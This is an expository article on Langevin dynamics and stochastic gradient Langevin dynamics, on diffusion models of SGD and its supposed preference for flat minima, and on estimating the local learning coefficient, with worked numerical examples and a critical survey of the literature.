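# Langevin dynamics in deep learning theory and developmental interpretability

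## Langevin dynamics as a way of sampling a distribution

Langevin dynamics is a random motion that combines drift down the slope of a function with Gaussian noise. It began in physics as a description of particles suspended in a fluid, and statisticians later adopted it for sampling from probability distributions. Some deep learning researchers use it to model stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks. Others run a sampling algorithm based on it, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in the neighbourhood of a trained network to estimate the network's local learning coefficient. This coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the tolerated rise in loss goes to zero. Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training, relies on these estimates.

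### Loss, minibatches and the posterior

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as w. The loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how badly the network does on data point i, and the training loss L(w) is the average of ℓᵢ(w) over all n data points. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step against it lowers the loss. Computing it takes a pass through all n points. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks b points at random, a minibatch, and uses the gradient on those alone:

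w ← w − η × (average of ∇ℓᵢ(w) over the minibatch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it at any single step, and this difference is the gradient noise.

SGD ends with one parameter setting, whereas Bayesian statistics gives a distribution over all possible settings. It starts from a prior density φ(w), chosen before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under a model with parameters w. If ℓᵢ(w) is the negative logarithm of the probability of data point i, as it is for the usual classification and next-word losses, the product is φ(w) exp(−nL(w)). Rescaling this product so that it integrates to one gives the posterior. The tempered posterior adds a parameter β, called the inverse temperature, and is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL(w)). At β = 0 the data have no influence, β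 = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a large β concentrates the probability where the loss is lowest. For example, suppose n = 1,000 and two settings with equal prior density differ in loss by 0.01. At β = 1, the setting with higher loss has exp(−10) times the posterior density of the other, or about one part in 22,000. At β = 0.1, the ratio is exp(−1), or about 37 percent.

All these distributions are proportional to exp(−U(w)), where U(w) = nβL(w) − log φ(w). For a network with millions of parameters, it is infeasible to tabulate exp(−U) or compute its normalizing constant, but a sampler requires neither. A sampler is a random process that spends time in each region in proportion to the target probability there, so its recorded positions serve as a sample.

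### The Langevin equation

In 1908 the French physicist Paul Langevin described the jitter of a particle in a fluid with Newton's law of motion and two forces, viscous drag and a rapidly fluctuating push from molecular collisions. Lemons and Gythiel (1997), in *Paul Langevin's 1908 paper "On the Theory of Brownian Motion"*, credit him with inventing an analytical approach to random processes that is still useful. When drag is so strong that inertia no longer matters, the velocity drops out of the description and the position alone follows the overdamped Langevin equation:

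dw = −½ ∇U(w) dt + dB

This is a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous motion with a deterministic drift and a random term. The drift points down the slope of U. The term dB is an increment of Brownian motion over a short time dt. Its coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance dt.

To see where the process ends up, imagine a great many copies of it and let p(w, t) be their density at time t. The Fokker–Planck equation governs how that density changes:

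∂p/∂t = ½ ∇·(p ∇U + ∇p)

The first term in the brackets comes from the drift, which carries copies downhill, and the second from the noise, which spreads them from crowded regions into sparse ones. If p = exp(−U)/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant, the chain rule gives ∇p = −p ∇U. The terms in the brackets then sum to zero at every w, so the density doesn't change over time, which makes this p the stationary distribution. The stationary distribution depends on the ratio of drift to noise. With the same drift and twice the noise variance, it would be proportional to exp(−U/2), which is flatter.

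Many papers write the drift as −∇U and the noise as √2 dB. This doubles the drift and the noise variance, so the process runs twice as fast but has the same stationary distribution. A step of h in that convention equals a step of ε = 2h in the one used here. In either form, knowing the stationary distribution doesn't tell us how long the process takes to reach it. If a high ridge separates two deep valleys of U, the process may stay in one of them for a very long time.

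### Finite steps

A computer cannot follow the equation continuously. The simplest substitute, the Euler–Maruyama method, holds the slope fixed for a short time ε and then recomputes it. With zₖ a fresh standard Gaussian number for each coordinate,

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (ε/2) ∇U(wₖ) + √ε zₖ

One parameter and a quadratic U are enough to show the error this causes. Take U = aw²/2, where a is the curvature. The target exp(−aw²/2) is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/a, which for a = 4 is 0.25. The step becomes wₖ₊₁ = (1 − aε/2) wₖ + √ε zₖ, so a stationary variance v has to satisfy v = (1 − aε/2)² v + ε. The solution is

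v = 1 / (a(1 − aε/4))

With a = 4 and ε = 0.2 this gives 0.3125, which is 25 percent too high. At ε = 0.02 the excess is 2 percent. When ε reaches 4/a, the factor 1 − aε/2 equals −1. Each step then moves w to the same distance on the opposite side of the minimum, and the noise accumulates, so the variance grows without limit. For larger ε, the overshoot also grows from step to step.

*Concentration of the Langevin Algorithm's Stationary Distribution* (2022) notes that the algorithm's stationary distribution differs from that of the continuous process for any positive step size, so the excess is not specific to the quadratic. A classical remedy treats each step as a proposal and accepts or rejects it by a rule that restores the exact target, but the rule requires computing U on the full dataset.

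Sampling is harder with several parameters, as Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019) show for a Gaussian target in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The steepest direction limits the step size, and the shallowest direction then determines how quickly the chain converges. If the curvatures are 4 and 0.04 and ε is 0.2, the influence of the starting point is multiplied by 0.6 at each step in the steep direction and by 0.996 in the shallow one. It falls to about a third after two steps in the steep direction and after 250 in the shallow one.

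### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Every step so far needs ∇U, and with it a pass through all n data points. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the full gradient with a minibatch estimate and kept the added Gaussian noise. With signs arranged to match U, and with β included (they took β = 1), their update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (εₜ/2) ĝ(wₜ) + √εₜ zₜ

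ĝ(w) = −∇log φ(w) + nβ × (average of ∇ℓᵢ(w) over the minibatch)

Two kinds of noise now enter each step. The added noise has variance ε. If V is the variance of the estimate ĝ, the minibatch noise has variance ε²V/4, because the step multiplies ĝ by ε/2. The ratio of the second to the first is εV/4, and it goes to zero with the step size. Hence Welling and Teh's prescription, which is to let the steps shrink under two conditions:

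Σ εₜ = ∞ and Σ εₜ² < ∞

The first condition lets the chain (one run of the sampler) travel any distance from its start. As long as V stays bounded, the second keeps the total variance of the minibatch noise finite, while the total variance of the added noise grows without limit. Steps of 1/t satisfy both conditions, steps of 1/t² violate the first, and steps of 1/√t violate the second.

Welling and Teh argue for convergence by grouping the late steps into blocks, so that the step sizes in each block add up to a small constant ε₀. Each block contains so many tiny steps that the gradient errors average out, and the block as a whole approximates a single ordinary Langevin step of size ε₀. They tried the method on a two-parameter model with a two-peaked posterior and 100 data points, using minibatches of one. The step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 over 10,000 passes through the data. The minibatch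 noise dominated at first and the added noise later, and the samples reproduced the posterior closely.

A chain explores more slowly as its steps shrink. According to Nemeth and Fearnhead, the best schedule decreases the step size as k^(−1/3) after k steps. The mean squared error of an average over K steps then falls as K^(−2/3), compared with 1/K for ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, so halving the typical error takes eight times as many steps instead of four. This schedule violates the second of the two conditions, because the sum of the squared step sizes, k^(−2/3), diverges. That condition is therefore stricter than necessary for averages to converge, although *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) still lists it as a requirement.

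In practice most people hold the step fixed, and they give up exactness by doing so. In the quadratic case with constant V, the equation for the stationary variance gains one term, v = (1 − aε/2)² v + ε + ε²V/4, and the solution is

v = (1 + εV/4) / (a(1 − aε/4))

The denominator carries the error from finite steps and the numerator the error from minibatches. For a = 4, where the correct value is 0.25, the formula gives:

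| Step size ε | Full gradient (V = 0) | Minibatch gradient (V = 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.3125 | 0.6250 |
| 0.02 | 0.2551 | 0.2806 |
| 0.002 | 0.2505 | 0.2530 |

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, derived this variance in their own notation and found that the mean stays correct at every stable step size. For more general targets, they bounded the mean squared error after K steps by a constant times ε² + 1/(Kε). The first term is the squared bias, and the second reflects the limited time the chain has covered. The best fixed step for a given K is of order K^(−1/3), which again yields an error of order K^(−2/3). Fixing the step therefore does not worsen the rate if K is known in advance, but running the chain longer at the same step will not remove the remaining bias. Vollmer and colleagues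 also proposed injecting less noise to make room for the minibatch noise, but this requires a good estimate of V, which Nemeth and Fearnhead regarded as an open problem in practice.

The bias can be large on big datasets. A common choice of step is ε = c/n. Since U is a sum over data points, the curvature a grows like n, while V grows like n²/b. The ratio εV/4 then grows like n/b, so the added noise becomes a minor part of the total. The variance of the true posterior shrinks like 1/n, but the variance of SGLD levels off at a constant. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved that under this scaling SGLD stays away from the posterior in Bayesian linear regression, and that for strongly convex U (curvature above a positive constant everywhere) its stationary distribution approaches that of plain SGD.

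The variance also doesn't fully describe the minibatch noise. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, measured the gap between SGLD's stationary distribution and the target by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For strongly convex U, their bound on the gap is proportional to ε if the gradient errors have a finite fourth moment, and to √ε if only their variance is finite. They illustrated the reason for the weaker bound with an example in which the gradient error is almost always zero and on rare occasions enormous, with its variance held fixed. The stationary variance agrees with the formula above however rare the spikes are, but the excess variance now comes from a few distant excursions, and moving these back contributes more to the Wasserstein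 distance than narrowing a slightly wide bell curve would. Like most theory of SGLD, these bounds assume that U has a single valley, which is not true of a neural network's loss.

### What a given accuracy costs

Minibatches reduce the computation per step but add noise, so their effect on total computation is not obvious. In *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017), Nagapetyan and colleagues concluded that the total computation SGLD needs does not depend on the minibatch size. In *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026), Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues traced that conclusion to bounds that were too loose and redid the analysis. They counted how many single-datapoint gradients a sampler needs to estimate the average of a sufficiently smooth function, with typical error δ, from the end points of independent chains. They assumed that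 the drift from every data point varies smoothly and pulls any two chains together.

When minibatches are small compared with the dataset, the costs are, up to constants and a shared logarithm:

| Dataset size | Full gradient | SGLD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n below 1/δ² | 1/δ³ | 1/(δ⁴n) |
| n above 1/δ² | n/δ | 1/δ² |

The two methods need about the same amount of computation near n = 1/δ. The full-gradient method needs less when n is smaller, and SGLD needs less when n is larger, with an amount that eventually stops depending on n. Simulations with a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior, δ = 0.001 and minibatches of 20 showed the same pattern. For the average of sin(w), the full method needed 57 million gradients at 100 data points and SGLD needed 240 million. At 100,000 points the figures were 90 million and 0.7 million, and at ten million points they were 6.9 billion and 0.4 million. The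 break-even point depends on the function being averaged. At 1,000 points SGLD needed fewer gradients than the full method for sin(w), but almost three times as many for sin(w) + |w| + 1.

Majka and colleagues say the computation required depends heavily on the minibatch size b. But in their formulas, on a big dataset, it barely changes until b reaches about 1/δ, and only then rises in proportion to b. In the simulations with 100,000 points, minibatches of 20, 50 and 100 required nearly the same amount of computation for sin(w). The 2017 conclusion was therefore wrong in general but close to right for small minibatches.

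### Chosen noise and noise from the data

Without its Gaussian noise term, the SGLD update is SGD, with learning rate η = nε/2 when β = 1 and the prior is flat. SGD's only noise comes from sampling minibatches. The covariance of this noise depends on the differences between the gradients of individual data points, which are larger in some directions than in others. SGLD adds Gaussian noise with the same variance ε in every direction, and its step size must be small enough for this added noise to dominate the minibatch noise. Welling and Teh's test for this therefore uses the direction in which the minibatch noise is strongest.

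The difference matters for any attempt to treat training itself as Langevin dynamics. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the continuous approximation of SGD reduces to Langevin dynamics if the noise covariance is the identity matrix or is replaced by its equilibrium value. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) proves its theorems for Langevin noise. It leaves their extension to minibatch SGD as a conjecture, partly because minibatch noise leads to a stationary distribution that depends on the data and varies by direction.

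For example, suppose there are two parameters and U has curvature 4 in both directions, so the target variance is 0.25 in both. Let V be 20 along the first direction and 0.2 along the second. At ε = 0.2, SGLD settles at variances of 0.625 and 0.316, while SGD settles at 0.3125 and 0.0031. At ε = 0.002, SGLD's variances are 0.2530 and 0.2505, close to the target, while SGD's are 0.0025 and 0.000025. As ε shrinks further, SGLD converges to the posterior and SGD to a single point. At every step size, SGD's variance is a hundred times larger in the first direction than in the second, even though U is the same in both.

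## Stochastic gradient descent modelled as a diffusion, and its preference for flat minima

To treat SGD as a diffusion, one looks for a stochastic differential equation (SDE) whose solutions have nearly the same distribution as SGD's iterates. Let C(w) be the covariance of the gradients of individual data points at w. A minibatch of b independent draws has gradient noise with covariance C(w)/b, so a step of SGD is

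wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ) + ηξₖ

where ξₖ has mean zero and covariance C(wₖ)/b. Now let each step take a time η, and consider the equation

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(ηC(w)/b) dB

An Euler–Maruyama step of length η for this equation has mean −η∇L(w) and covariance η²C(w)/b, the same as an SGD step. Unlike the noise in the Langevin equation, this noise vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero, leaving only the gradient term.

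Li, Tai and E derived the equation heuristically in the 2015 version of *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* and proved its accuracy in a 2017 version. Their theorem fixes a training time T, which corresponds to about T/η steps. For any sufficiently smooth function g that grows no faster than a polynomial, the average of g over runs of SGD differs from its average over solutions of the SDE by at most a constant times η at every step up to T. This is a first-order weak approximation, which compares distributions rather than individual runs. The noise in each SGD step therefore need not be Gaussian, as Li, Tai and E (2018) point out in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*. The constant may depend on T, so the theorem doesn't cover the limit of infinite training time.

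The error falls to order η² if the drift descends L + (η/4)|∇L|² instead of L. Following −∇L continuously for a time η moves w by −η∇L + (η²/2)A∇L, where A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second term arises because the gradient changes along the way. A step of SGD goes straight, so it has no such term. The gradient of (η/4)|∇L|² is (η/2)A∇L, so descending it for a time η adds −(η²/2)A∇L, which cancels the second term.

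An example from Li and colleagues has one parameter and two data points with losses (w − 1)² − 1 and (w + 1)² − 1, which average to w². Starting from w = 1 with η = 0.1 and minibatches of one gives:

| | Mean after 10 steps | Long-run variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.107 | 0.111 |
| First-order SDE | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| Second-order SDE | 0.111 | 0.091 |

The correction makes the mean much more accurate and the long-run variance slightly less accurate. This is consistent with the theorem, because the error in the variance is of order η² with or without the correction.

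### The stationary distribution near a minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what SGD with a constant learning rate samples once it has settled around a minimum. They made four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C/b is constant over the region that the iterates visit.
- The steps are small enough for the SDE to replace them.
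- The iterates stay where the loss is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction.

The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C

With a single parameter and curvature a, the pull toward the minimum reduces the variance v at rate 2av, while the noise adds ηC/b per unit of time. The two effects balance when v = ηC/(2ab).

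The shape of the distribution depends on C. Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 100, and let η = 0.002 and b = 1. If the noise has variance 1 in both directions, the stationary variances are 0.001 and 0.00001. They fall as 1/curvature, as in Langevin dynamics, and for n = 1,000 and a flat prior they happen to equal the posterior variances. If instead C = A, so that the noise is stronger in the direction of higher curvature, both variances are 0.001 and the distribution of the iterates no longer reflects the difference in curvature.

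Mandt and colleagues used the equation to tune SGD as a sampler. The learning rate that brings its stationary distribution closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence is (2b/n) times the number of parameters divided by the trace of C. In the example with C = A, this makes both variances about 0.00002, which is one-fiftieth of the posterior variance in the shallow direction and twice the posterior variance in the steep one. Changing the learning rate cannot correct the shape of the distribution, but multiplying the gradient by a suitable multiple of C⁻¹ can, and under the four assumptions it yields the exact posterior. On a linear regression with 11 features, the divergence from the posterior was 18.7 for plain SGD, 0.7 for SGD with this matrix and 2.9 for SGLD. The predicted covariances matched the measured ones well, but these tests used linear and logistic regression, where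 the loss has one valley.

Mandt and colleagues also derived a limit on how fast stochastic gradient methods can sample from the posterior. Suppose the dataset is large and comes from the model, so that C = A. Then averaging SGD's iterates over one pass through the data gives approximately one draw from the posterior. No method that uses only stochastic gradients can locate the minimum more efficiently than this averaging, so none can produce more than about one independent posterior sample per pass. This is compatible with the finding of Majka and colleagues that the computation SGLD needs to reach a fixed error eventually stops growing with n, because by then the posterior's width, about 1/√n, is smaller than that error.

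### Finite steps and flat directions

At the finite learning rates used in practice, the SDE can incorrectly predict whether SGD settles. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-parameter model in which each minibatch has its own slope and curvature. Suppose the curvature has mean 1 and variance 3.5 across minibatches, the gradient noise at the minimum has variance 1, and the learning rate η is 0.5. In the SDE, the drift reduces the parameter's variance v at rate 2v and the noise increases it at rate 0.5 + 1.75v, so v settles at 2. In actual SGD, each step multiplies the variance by the average of (1 − η × curvature)², which is 1.125, and then adds 0.25. If SGD starts at the minimum, the variance is about 260,000 after 100 steps.

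The discrepancy comes from the squared mean gradient, (∇L)², which contributes to the spread of SGD at order η², the same order as the noise term that the SDE keeps. The drift correction of Li and colleagues doesn't help, since it lowers the predicted variance to 0.67. With η = 0.1 the SDE gives a variance of 0.061 and SGD gives 0.065, so the discrepancy is due to large steps and doesn't contradict the theorem.

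The failure can occur even when the curvature is constant. On a quadratic loss, SGD becomes unstable at curvature 2/η, whereas the SDE with constant noise has a finite variance at any positive curvature. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, note that networks trained by gradient descent typically operate near this threshold, known as the edge of stability. Their equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters retain the threshold. In a small network that separates handwritten zeros from ones, the equations predicted the total variance to within 10 percent at low and intermediate noise, but they failed when the parameter distribution became strongly non-Gaussian.

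Ignashin and colleagues found a different difficulty in nearly flat directions, where the variance keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while in steep directions it levels off. They saw this difference in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. They also ran 50 copies of a model with 6.6 million parameters from the same point and measured the variance in the 20 steepest directions. It levelled off at a value roughly independent of curvature and proportional to η, and the SDE increasingly underestimated it as η grew. This larger test covered only steep directions, so the evidence that the variance keeps growing in flat ones comes from the small model.

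The SDE also predicts spreading when no gradient pulls the weights back, so the spreading is consistent with the SDE. However, the spreading contradicts the assumption that SGD has reached a stationary distribution. In a direction of curvature a, the variance takes about 1/(2ηa) steps to approach its final value, which is 500,000 steps for η = 0.01 and a = 0.0001.

### The case for flat minima

A flat minimum is one around which the loss rises slowly. Many researchers believe that SGD tends to find flat minima and that this helps explain why trained networks do well on new data. Modelling SGD as a diffusion gives an argument for why it would tend to find them.

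Suppose the gradient noise has the same variance c in every direction and at every w. The SDE is then Langevin dynamics, and its stationary density is proportional to exp(−L(w)/τ), where τ = ηc/(2b) plays the part of a temperature. Suppose also that training lasts long enough to reach this distribution, and that the loss is quadratic around each minimum. The probability of finding SGD near a minimum with loss L₀ and Hessian A is then proportional to

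exp(−L₀/τ) / √det A

In one dimension, if two equally deep minima have curvatures 1 and 100, the flatter one holds ten times as much probability mass as the sharper one at any temperature. If the curvatures differ by a factor of 100 in each of ten directions, the ratio is ten billion to one. Depth also affects the ratio. At τ = 0.001, the two minima in the one-dimensional case hold equal mass if the sharper one's loss is only 0.0023 lower.

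Linking a preference for flat minima to performance on new data requires the further premise that a solution robust to small changes in its parameters is also robust to a change of data. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, call this intuition "rather questionable".

The time to escape from a minimum is typically exponential in the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. Mandt and colleagues rely on this to justify a stationary distribution around one minimum, but it also makes equilibrium between minima implausible. A barrier of 0.02 at τ = 0.001 multiplies the escape time by e²⁰, or about 500 million. Even where the SDE is accurate over a fixed training time, training may not have reached the SDE's equilibrium.

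Neural networks also have degenerate minima, where the curvature is zero in some directions. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ might have the loss L = (w₁w₂ − 1)². Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is then a minimum where the determinant of the Hessian is zero, so the formula above assigns each point infinite mass. The integral of exp(−L/τ) is also infinite, so there is no equilibrium distribution without a prior or weight decay. The local learning coefficient measures the volume around a degenerate minimum without the quadratic approximation.

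Many papers take the gradient noise covariance C to be proportional to the Hessian, reasoning that both equal the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to a change in parameters. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) objects that this equality requires the model to reproduce the distribution of the labels. With fixed labels and the usual classification loss, the model would have to give every correct label probability 1, which requires infinitely large weights. Zhang, Yang and Tu measured noise and curvature along the 1,000 steepest directions of single fully connected layers. The noise variance followed a power of the curvature, with an exponent near 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for the classification loss. Their theory bounds the exponent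 between 1 and 2.

If one inserts these exponents into the equation of Mandt and colleagues and neglects the noise's correlations between directions, Langevin dynamics seems to describe the spread poorly. It would make the variance 100 times smaller in a direction with 100 times the curvature. For the same two directions, an exponent of 1 makes the variances equal, as in the steep directions that Ignashin and colleagues measured, and an exponent of 1.4 makes the variance about six times larger in the more curved direction. The fits hold within a layer, but exponents differ between layers, and the layers together need not follow one power law.

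Noise that varies with position also affects how probable each minimum is. Consider two minima of the same depth and curvature, separated by a barrier of height 0.004, with τ = 0.001 on one side and 0.002 on the other. Solving for the stationary density gives the side with less noise about ten times the mass. Doubling the noise has the same effect as the hundredfold difference in curvature in the earlier example. If sharp minima are noisier, this strengthens the preference for flat ones, but the added preference comes from the noise rather than the volume of the valley.

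**Reparametrization.** In the network with two weights, w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 give the same output for every input. The trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Since rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, sharpness alone cannot explain how well it predicts. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) traces this objection to a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues.

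Ahmed and colleagues reply with a measure that doesn't depend on the coordinates, the trace of G⁻¹A, where G is the Fisher information matrix. An invertible change of coordinates transforms G and A in the same way at a minimum of the loss, so the trace stays the same. To show that SGD prefers minima where this trace is small, they assume that G is positive definite around every minimum, that the training loss there is zero, that the gradient noise has covariance (η/b)G, and that barriers separate the minima.

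These assumptions are inconsistent. The classification loss is zero on the training set only when the model gives every training label probability 1. G, computed on the training inputs, is then zero and has no inverse. G also has no inverse along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, because moving along the curve leaves the predictions unchanged. The invariant measure is therefore undefined in the example that motivates it.

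The stationary density that Ahmed and colleagues propose balances drift against noise only if G is twice the identity matrix, which again makes the noise equal in all directions. In their derivation, the mass of a minimum is 1/√det A, and G appears only because they multiply and divide by its determinant, as they acknowledge. Their bound on the error on new data, as printed, has the invariant sharpness in a denominator, so the bound is lower for sharper minima. Dinh and colleagues' objection to the link between flatness and prediction therefore stands. Their objection is weaker against the claim that SGD prefers flat minima, because SGD itself depends on the choice of coordinates.

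### A preference for low gradient noise

SGD can favour some minima over others without jumping between valleys. If the minima form a connected set, it can drift along them. The correction (η/4)|∇L|² suggests where it will go. Applying the correction to each minibatch's loss and averaging over minibatches gives

(η/4)|∇L|² + (η/(4b)) tr C

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie et al., 2026) uses this split to explain which solutions SGD selects. The first term is zero at every minimum of L, but the second, in which tr C is the total variance of the individual gradients, generally is not. Among minima with the same loss, SGD should therefore drift toward those with the least gradient noise. This is a form of implicit regularization, since training acts as if the loss included a penalty on gradient noise.

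They trained the two-weight network to copy its input from noisy labels. The inputs and the label noise both had variance 1. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the total gradient variance is 4(w₁² + w₂²), which is 17 at w₁ = 2 and falls to its minimum of 8 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = −1. With η = 0.01 and minibatches of one, SGD quickly reached the curve and then drifted slowly to one of these two points. In larger linear networks, the choice of coordinates changed the outcome. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the network could represent the same functions as before, but the learned weights collapsed to zero, which generally did not happen without this change.

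Schmid and Murray derive a similar penalty from the spread of the parameters. In their equations, the mean of the parameters over many runs descends L + ½ tr(ΣA), and the second term pushes it away from high curvature. Once SGD has settled, ½ tr(ΣA) equals (η/(4b)) tr C by the equation of Mandt and colleagues, so the two penalties have the same value. However, Schmid and Murray hold Σ fixed when they take the gradient, so the two penalties may not always push in the same direction.

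In the two-weight network, C is twice the Hessian, so the points with the least noise are also the flattest. Xu and colleagues solved a model in which the points with the least noise need not be the flattest, a linear network of any depth that learns a linear map from noisy labels with several outputs. Its minima can be arbitrarily sharp. Those that minimize the loss plus the gradient-noise penalty all have the same sharpness, and they are the flattest minima only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction.

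Their formula can be applied to a two-layer network that learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. If the label noise has standard deviations 1 and 10, the selected minimum is 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one. With standard deviations 1 and 100, it is 18 times as sharp. Moving to a sharper minimum can lower the total gradient noise because it makes the network less sensitive to the noisier output and more sensitive to the quieter one.

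Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including transformers, and found that sharpness increased as the label noise became more uneven. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, which is consistent with minibatch noise being the cause. The theory describes the minima of the modified loss, not the path SGD takes to them. It includes only the leading effect of the learning rate, and the behaviour at large learning rates remains an open question. Xu and colleagues suggest that uneven label noise may also explain why language models become sharper during training, since common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

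## Estimating the local learning coefficient with SGLD

Around a minimum with positive curvature in all d directions, the parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most a small amount r fill an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to r^(d/2)/√det A, where A is the Hessian. This formula fails at a degenerate minimum, where det A is zero. The volume is still finite, but it depends on higher-order terms of the loss, which the Hessian leaves out. For example, the losses u⁴ and u⁶ both have zero curvature at u = 0, but for r = 0.0001 the region where the loss is at most r extends to |u| = 0.1 for u⁴ and to |u| = 0.22 for u⁶.

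### Volume scaling

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast this volume shrinks. Let V(r) be the volume of the parameters in a small ball around a local minimum w* whose loss is at most L(w*) + r. As r goes to zero,

V(r) ≈ c r^λ (−log r)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In this definition L is the population loss, the average over the distribution that the data come from. Some simple losses have these values at the origin:

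| Loss | Volume for small r | λ | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u² | 2√r | 1/2 | 1 |
| u⁴ | 2r^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| u₁² + … + u_d² | constant × r^(d/2) | d/2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | constant × √r | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 4√r (1 + ½ log(1/r)), with u and v between −1 and 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

A parameter that the data fully determine contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient. The loss (u + v)² depends only on the sum of its two parameters, so together they contribute 1/2. For u²v², the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, and its volume shrinks slightly more slowly than √r because of the logarithmic factor.

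Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the LLC is 1/2 at every minimum, however sharp, because the loss is constant along the curve of minima and rises quadratically across it. Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness therefore doesn't apply to the LLC.

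But a low LLC doesn't mean that the network computes a simple function. Lau and colleagues give the example of the one-parameter model w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 if the function to learn is the identity, but only 1/16 if it is the lookup table. The model computes the lookup table at w = 0, and near that point its output barely depends on w.

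The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with degenerate minima. Under technical conditions on the model and the prior, the unnormalized posterior mass near w* is, for large n, about exp(−nL(w*)) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), where L is now the training loss. If two regions have the same training loss and their LLCs are 10 and 11, the first has more posterior mass by a factor that grows like n. The smallest LLC among the global minima is the learning coefficient of the whole model. Takio and Suzuki (2025) note in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* that the learning coefficient is 3/4 instead of 3/2 for a mixture of two Gaussians with three free parameters, fitted to data from a single Gaussian. These results concern Bayesian posteriors, and Lau and colleagues only suspect that the LLC plays a similar role in SGD.

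### The estimator

Measuring a volume directly in millions of dimensions is infeasible, but a sampler can find the exponent. Suppose that m = 1 and that the sampler weights each parameter setting near w* by exp(−nβ × excess loss). Since V(r) is proportional to r^λ, the excess loss r then has a density proportional to r^(λ−1) exp(−nβr). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ. Lau and colleagues' estimator does this with the training loss:

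λ̂ = nβ × (mean of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

For the loss u², the samples follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). This is also the mean loss, so the estimate is 1/2. For the loss u⁴, the function u exp(−nβu⁴) goes to zero as u → ±∞, so its derivative integrates to zero. This gives 1 − 4nβ × (mean of u⁴) = 0, so the estimate is 1/4. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000. The samples then spread to about |u| = 0.003 for u² and 0.04 for u⁴, but the mean loss for u⁴ is half as large.

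β is kept small because the training loss differs randomly from the population loss. Suppose the data are n draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has one parameter u, the mean. The training loss is lowest at the sample average x̄ instead of at 0, and the estimate at the true value u = 0 is ½ − ½βnx̄². Since nx̄² averages 1, the estimate at β = 1 averages 0 and is negative for about a third of datasets. At β = 1/log n and n = 1,000,000, it averages 0.46. In singular models, the expansion that Takio and Suzuki quote has a random error that shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so halving it from its size at n = 1,000 takes a trillion data points.

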